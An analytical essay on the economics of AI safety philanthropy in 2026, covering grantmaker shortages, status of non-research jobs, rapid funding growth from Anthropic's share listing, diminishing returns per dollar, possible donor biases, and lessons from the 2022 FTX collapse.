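Marcus Abramovitch tried to test whether grantmakers are in short supply by estimating their workload. He assumed there were about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. That is about three organisations of average size, which seemed to him a light load. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low, and that the number of people who *could* work on AI safety with funding mattered more. Hazell spent 20 minutes on his own estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers and has little confidence in it. Still, the ratio suggests that renewing existing grants can't take up all of grantmakers' time, which again leaves active grantmaking as the main reason to hire.

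The $30 million figure also overstates what a new grantmaker adds. Muehlhauser wrote that without the hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. If a year's delay makes a grant 20% less valuable, spending $30 million a year sooner is worth about $6 million, which is still a lot for one person to add. If funding keeps growing faster than the number of grantmakers, the backlog may never clear, and the value added could be much closer to $30 million.

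Funders could also get more from the grantmakers they have. One reader suggested investigating each grant less thoroughly, and Hazell thinks funders have already begun to do so. In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (2026) proposes that some people work out what the field needs and write detailed plans, so that grantmakers only have to judge whether an applicant could carry one out. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to run the project.

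### Is low status to blame?

People are polite to grantmakers because they control money, but Hazell says colleagues rarely know who was behind a good grant, while a researcher has a paper to show. He believes this is one reason people who know AI safety well underrate the job. If he is right, status has little effect on the 1,500 people who applied and much more on a few dozen who would easily have met the standard but never considered the job.

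Kim's simpler explanation is that such people already have important jobs and rarely want to leave them. If one of them moved into grantmaking, the field would lose the work they were doing before. A grantmaker who spoke to Zurek gave this as a reason for hiring young people and letting them learn, although that grantmaker had also started young.

In *Interesting vs. Important Work*, David Manheim argues that interest and status distort the choice of work more generally. People give fascinating subjects slightly more attention than they deserve, so those subjects become crowded and each additional person contributes less. He admits he did this himself when he wrote a paper about the limits to value in a finite universe while also working on state legislation about laboratory accidents. He implies that the paper was more fun and the legislation more useful.

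Manheim's examples were easy to attack. Commenters thought that at most five people, and perhaps only one, worked full time on one of them, infinite ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes when the amount of good or bad is infinite. Manheim replied that he was worried about the movement's direction as it grew, but a critic asked why a real bias wasn't visible after more than ten years.

Another commenter thought Manheim had the status of abstract work backwards. They had become much better known after moving from theoretical alignment research to forecasting, where it is easier to produce work to show people. The MATS figures fit the commenter's account better than Manheim's. In summer 2026, 1,683 applicants expressed interest in empirical research and 687 in theory (applicants could choose both). Manheim's broader contrast between policy research and policy activism is more convincing,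 because activists seem short of both money and status.

### Operations jobs

People in effective altruism often complain that research has higher status than operations. Operations staff manage the money, hiring and events that researchers depend on, and their successes are easy to overlook. Zurek argues that AI safety even rewards researchers more than leaders, whereas people in most companies compete to become the boss. However, she found no systematic data on whether the field is short of leaders.

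Kairos and Constellation blame the training system. They count about 20 fellowships for researchers and seven for everyone else, which train around 300 people a year. Research fellows outnumber the others by seven or eight to one, but the post's rough figures for existing jobs suggest a similar or larger ratio, so the fellowship numbers are weak evidence of a mismatch. The hiring evidence is more persuasive. They report that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five are qualified. However, the two organisations were advertising their own solution and didn't name the employers. Zurek reports similar difficulties, but she trained on a Constellation fellowship, so her account isn't entirely independent.

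If hundreds of people apply for these jobs, low status can't be the only problem. Some applicants may be applying everywhere. UCLA Anderson Review describes an economic model in which the most attractive employers choose first and the people they reject move on to the next employer. A lesser-known organisation can therefore receive many applications but few strong ones.

The employers may also be asking for the wrong qualifications. Kairos and Constellation say that many of these jobs require a deep understanding of AI safety. But several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to develop. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years' experience, who wanted to do the work despite its low status but found entering the field the most complicated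 career change they had made.

People who have done both kinds of work disagree about which matters more. One former employee of a research organisation had been an average researcher at best and thought moving into management had done much more good. A former colleague ran operations there for four years while the organisation grew from about 10 people to more than 100, but doubted that this had achieved much, because good operations staff seemed fairly easy to replace. Both could be right about their own jobs, since an organisation may find only one suitable senior manager who knows the field but probably has several good candidates for an accounting job.

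Funders can make unglamorous jobs easier to enter by paying for training that people already respect. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes how fellows can also work as junior grantmakers at Coefficient, where they investigate grants, develop ideas for new projects and pitch them to possible founders. Coefficient can watch them work before deciding whether to hire them, and it should learn more from that than from another 1,500 applications.

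## Neglectedness when money is plentiful

Coefficient needs more grantmakers because the field's funding has grown so quickly. Benjamin Hilton estimated for 80,000 Hours that the world spent around $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. According to an estimate posted on LessWrong, donors will give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion in 2026, about 32 times the 2020 estimate, with three-quarters of it going through Coefficient.

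The two counts differ in scope. Hilton included only work on risks that could end or permanently cripple humanity. The 2026 estimate covers donations to AI safety nonprofits more generally, but leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Still, the growth is too large for these differences to explain. Even if a broader count had found $100 million in 2020, funding would still have grown 16-fold.

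Much of the increase came in the past year. Manifund's figures for the main funders add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.84 billion in 2026, slightly more than three times as much. The real increase is probably smaller, because some of the 2026 figures are targets and some belong to funders with no figure for 2025. For the eight funders that gave at least $1 million in 2025, the 2026 total is about 2.5 times the 2025 total.

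### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial sale that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money that depend on those shares. The table shows the value of each at the initial price of $83 a share.

| Source | Value at $83 | When the shares can move | Conditions |
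|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $70 billion | No timetable yet | No lobbying or political giving |
| Employees' pledged shares and Anthropic's matching gifts | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Anthropic adds one or three shares for each one pledged |
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion | Some around May 2027, the rest by November | Voluntary and revocable |

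Some shareholders may be able to sell sooner. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), on a German stock-news site, reports that up to 303 million shares, less than 2% of the company, can trade after 15 December. The founders have already sold a few shares, raising about $1.96 billion between them in the initial sale, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. That is more than the whole field's estimated funding for 2026, though nobody has said they will give it away.

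The share price later rose from $82.79 at the close on 25 November to $106.45 at the close on 30 November, after Anthropic announced that it would pause early training of its next model until at least January as a precaution. The rise added about $32 billion to the value of the founders' pledge, or 20 times what AI safety nonprofits expect to receive this year.

Only part of this money will go to AI safety. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic named AI's effects on jobs as a possible use of the Public Benefit Fund, and that much of the company's safety research will stay in-house. An Associated Press story on KSL describes charities for global health and animal welfare preparing for donations from Anthropic's 5,300 employees.

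It is also unclear how many of those employees think like effective altruists. Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least 50 current and former staff who have signed a public pledge, closely tied to the movement, to give away 10% of their income. That is about 1% of the present workforce. But the signatories include three of the co-founders, so they may control a much larger share of the money.

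Before Anthropic's shares began trading, the writer who made the $1.6 billion estimate guessed that about 7% of the company's value would end up paying for good AI safety work. The guess assumed that founders would spend 17% of their stake this way, staff 14% and investors 3.5%. At a value of $1.5 trillion, 7% is $105 billion, or about 65 years of funding at the 2026 rate. The writer warned readers not to rely on these percentages, but even a tenth of that sum, $10.5 billion, is more than six times what donors will give this year.

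### What a dollar is worth after funding triples

Under the logarithmic formula, tripling a field's funding cuts the value of its next dollar to a third, and the 32-fold growth since 2020 would cut it to about 3% of its earlier value. If progress instead follows the square root of funding, the next dollar is worth 58% as much after a tripling and 18% after a 32-fold increase.

These figures are for a fixed set of opportunities. The next dollar can do as much good as earlier ones if the field produces new projects as fast as it gets new money, or if the problem becomes more serious.

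The best evidence for new projects comes from Coefficient's technical safety team. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and Coefficient reported that the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. Under the formula, the team's last dollar in 2025 should have done less than 30% as much good as its last in 2024. But Coefficient was judging its own grants, and the overall distribution can look steady while the last few grants get worse.

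Another possible explanation for that result is less encouraging. The team tripled its staff over the same period, so it may have been working through good proposals that nobody had had time to investigate. The formula assumes that funders pay for the best projects first, which a short-staffed funder can't do. If so, the value of a dollar will hold up until the backlog runs out and then fall.

Higher stakes can explain only part of the gap. Hilton put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century at around 10%. Even if catastrophe were now certain, the problem would be only ten times as important, not enough to offset 32-fold growth. Christiano's 2026 estimate was a 15% risk of losing control of AI within three years. If that is about right, the danger is close enough that a dollar spent this year is worth much more than one spent in 2035, but not necessarily as much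 as one spent in 2020.

Safety funding is also still tiny compared with spending on AI itself, but a donor can't tell from that comparison whether any good project lacks money. Hilton compared the $50 million for 2020 with the billions spent on making AI more capable. Anthropic alone has about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is 44 times the safety field's estimated funding, so by this measure, which tracks how fast the problem is growing, AI safety may be no less neglected than it was.

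Some people who have looked at individual projects think the next grant is still excellent. The person who made the $1.6 billion estimate thinks another $1 billion for nonprofits would lower the chance of an AI takeover by about 0.15 percentage points. Coefficient has said the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, because they are in areas where Good Ventures is a poor fit. Coefficient wants those donors to give, so it has a reason to estimate generously. Still, its claim is consistent with the kinds of work Good Ventures dropped in 2024.

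So there is decent evidence that good projects have kept up with the money in 2026, though much of that evidence comes from people who make grants or raise funds. The next few years look different. The same LessWrong writer calculated that paying for AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence arrives would cost about $7 billion in today's money. The writer assumed that spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows by 60% annually, while money set aside for later years doubles annually, so each year costs 80% as much in today's money as the one before. The total is very sensitive to these rates, and would be about $30 billion if spending grew by 90% a year. Both totals are well below $105 billion, so if that much money arrives, ordinary nonprofits will be far from neglected.

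### What donors from AI companies may leave out

A field with plenty of money can still have groups that nobody funds. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that critics of AI companies, such as PauseAI and MIRI, won't get much of the money from Anthropic's shares. Commenters on effective altruist forums go further and expect most of it to fund the kind of technical research that AI companies already do.

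Self-interest is one reason to expect this, since many of these donors will still own shares in an AI company after they start giving. Their beliefs may matter more. People who think that nobody can build advanced AI safely tend not to take jobs building it, so Anthropic's staff are probably more optimistic than average about technical solutions. A donor who shares that optimism could sincerely see little point in a campaign to stop the work.

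Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. He also wrote that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A reviewer that depends on donations from Anthropic's employees might technically comply with that rule, but it would have an obvious reason to soften its criticism.

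Anthropic, however, gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The company has also said that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause AI development, and that it would expect to do so itself if its rivals verifiably did the same. In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI laws that included a "speed limit" of 60 to 90 days.

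These examples are evidence against the prediction that the money will go only to technical research, but weaker evidence that it will reach Anthropic's opponents. Anthropic says it supports policies such as tighter chip export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. A donor can favour a pause that every company observes and still refuse to pay for protests outside their own office. Critics on LessWrong also doubt that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about slowing down, because the company has kept racing.

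There is a similar dispute about the existing funders. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing her group money because it serves Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it. According to Manifund, Coefficient and Good Ventures now also keep no stake by default in the for-profit AI companies they invest in. These steps answer the charge of personal gain fairly well, but friendships and shared opinions could still affect the grants.

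The form of the gifts will also limit what they can fund. Many employees will probably give through donor-advised funds, which often refuse to support lobbying groups, and the Public Benefit Fund rules out lobbying altogether.

If Anthropic's staff pay for technical research, funders who used to support it can spend more on campaigning. But they have to be willing to switch, and Good Ventures has already declined some political work. New foundations may also crowd into familiar areas. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation overlap a good deal, for example in work to help society withstand harm from AI.

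Groups may also change their behaviour before they receive any money. A comment on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum post about sudden wealth, suggests that people might stop arguing for a pause to avoid annoying future donors. The commenter proposes that organisations disclose how much of their income comes from people in the AI industry, and that many of them cap the share. The most sensitive groups would take no large gifts from such people. A cap would protect a group's independence but leave it dependent on the smaller pool of other donors.

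### MacAskill's list

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, thinks that the movement should look beyond traditional AI safety. In a 2025 essay he urged it to take on the wider task of making the transition to a world with very advanced AI go well. The problems he considered neglected included:

- what character and values companies give their AI systems
- the welfare of digital minds
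- what economic and political rights AI systems should have
- AI that persuades people or damages their ability to reason together
- AI tools that improve reasoning, decisions and coordination
- the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power

This list addresses the problem that plentiful money creates. Suppose one of MacAskill's problems receives $10 million a year and is a tenth as important as AI safety, but equally tractable. Under the logarithmic formula, the next dollar spent on it does 16 times as much good as the next dollar spent on AI safety, which receives $1.6 billion.

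That calculation is easy to misuse, because a narrow enough topic always looks neglected. The entries on the list also differ in how neglected they are. AI companies already work on character, and Anthropic employs Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles that guide its model's behaviour. Foundations may spend little on the subject, but it isn't neglected if company spending counts. Seizures of power are a better candidate for a neglected topic, because research on them would have to examine how the leaders of AI companies might misuse their position. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on its general shareholder matters. The new donors are poorly placed to fund scrutiny of that arrangement, and a researcher might not want their money.

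### Give now or wait?

Most of Anthropic's shareholders can't give much before spring 2027. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity team, argued that other donors should therefore give first, because a donation does more good before a lot of other money reaches the same charities.

Under the logarithmic formula, other things equal, a donor should wait only if their investments will grow faster than the field's funding. Suppose funding grows by 60% a year. A donor who invests $1 at an ordinary 7% return has $1.07 a year later, but each dollar then does only 62.5% as much good as a dollar given today, so the gift does as much good as giving about 67 cents now. A donor who can double their money in a year should wait, because their gift will then do as much good as giving $1.25 now.

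Money can also buy things now that it can't buy later. A new policy group may need years to earn officials' trust, and people who could lead it may have taken other jobs by the time a large foundation notices the gap. Large new funders will probably begin with existing organisations, so a small donor who helps to start one can influence much bigger grants. Suppose $100,000 gives a project a 10% chance of later attracting $10 million, so that on average it redirects $1 million. This is a gain only if the project is better than whatever would have received that money. If it is 20% better, the gain is equivalent to $200,000 of ordinary grants, or twice the original gift.

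Some proposals also cover people whose wealth is still in locked shares. Anthropic employees could borrow against their future giving, or swap with a donor who has cash. The donor would support AI safety today, and the employee would give to another cause later in return.

The strongest argument for waiting is that AI systems might eventually do most AI research themselves. Donors could then rent computers to run thousands of AI systems as safety researchers, which would use far more money than today's nonprofits could ever absorb. The writer who made the $7 billion estimate would spend most of the field's money this way and considers planning for it extremely neglected, but also thinks that $1 million set aside for computing does 0.4 units of good, compared with 1.5 units if nonprofits receive it now. So even on this view, nonprofits should get money first, and the reserve is for donors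 who have more than nonprofits can use. The reserve would be worthless if AI companies refused to sell computing time when it mattered most.

The writer also thinks that someone who invests aggressively in AI could multiply their share of the world's wealth 400-fold before superintelligence arrives, but calls that number unstable. The writer reasons partly that AI companies might grow from 4% to 60% of global wealth, and that borrowing and good choices could increase the gain. Commenters objected that borrowing can wipe out an investor who is only slightly wrong, and that small funds with spectacular returns can't take in hundreds of billions of dollars.

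Donors who wait to give can sell their Anthropic shares early and buy something unrelated to AI. They give up some possible gains, but they will still have money if Anthropic fails, when donors who kept their shares will all have less to give and each remaining dollar for AI safety will be worth more. The Next Web similarly notes that the new philanthropy as a whole depends on a handful of AI companies, whether the money comes from founders, staff or corporate budgets.

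For someone with modest savings and ordinary investments, the case for giving now seems stronger, provided they know of a good project. That condition matters more than the exact growth rate, because a hurried gift to a project half as good loses more than waiting a year at 7% would.

### The money that vanished in 2022

The movement has had a sudden inflow of money before. In 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from the founders of FTX, offered large sums for AI safety and other work on the long-term future. One person who lived through it recalls that AI safety funding seemed to double and that people quit their jobs to start organisations. FTX collapsed a few months later and the money disappeared, but those people were still in the field, so grants became much harder to get than before.

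The fund awarded roughly $150 million to $200 million, according to a comment on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, and some of the largest grants went to bioscience firms with no clear link to effective altruism. The total was far smaller than the Anthropic pledges, but it was enough to change how people behaved. In April 2022 a widely read forum post warned of applicants who boasted online that they had pretended to care about a cause to get a grant.

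In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe (2026) writes that getting a grant in that period "basically required that you had a pulse and sounded like an EA". A reply pointed out that the Future Fund supported only long-term causes, and that charities for animals and the global poor were still short of money. Large gaps also remained in work on pandemics and nuclear war. Rowe accepted that his description was too broad.

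A funder with three times as much money should lower its bar and accept some projects it would have rejected before, because the best ones already have what they need. Rowe and others describe a different change, a decline in checking, which lets in projects that aren't worth funding at any budget. It can also damage trust, because living frugally used to be good evidence that someone cared about the work, and high salaries weaken that evidence.

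Rowe felt the same slippage returning in the spring of 2026. He had offers of very well-paid jobs with no clear benefit to the world and felt daily pressure to move to San Francisco. He was leaving his job to start a charity with a narrow aim. He and others estimated that this was the best use of his time, but people in the movement kept hinting that it was a mistake. Many people he knew were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. One reader replied that these people might disagree with Rowe about what works, and that it would be better to argue about particular projects. Rowe acknowledged that he might just fit in less well than he used to.

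Unlike FTX, Anthropic earns real revenue, and Kaufman notes that courts wouldn't reclaim gifts of honestly earned shares even if the whole industry collapsed. After FTX failed, some grantees returned money voluntarily or as part of settlements. One participant in the later discussion thought the movement should have saved its FTX money, but another replied that unspent grants were especially easy to claw back. With Anthropic, the danger is instead that a charity hires staff because of a pledge, and then the share price falls or the donor changes their mind.

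Plentiful money also makes neglected projects easier to fake. Few experts can check them, and the applicants often have no track record, so an impostor can look much like an unknown researcher with a good idea. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggests asking applicants to show useful work on the problem that nobody else has done, such as a detailed analysis. A grantmaker could check that work without relying on famous names. The requirement would favour people who can afford to work unpaid for a month, unless a small grant covered that time.
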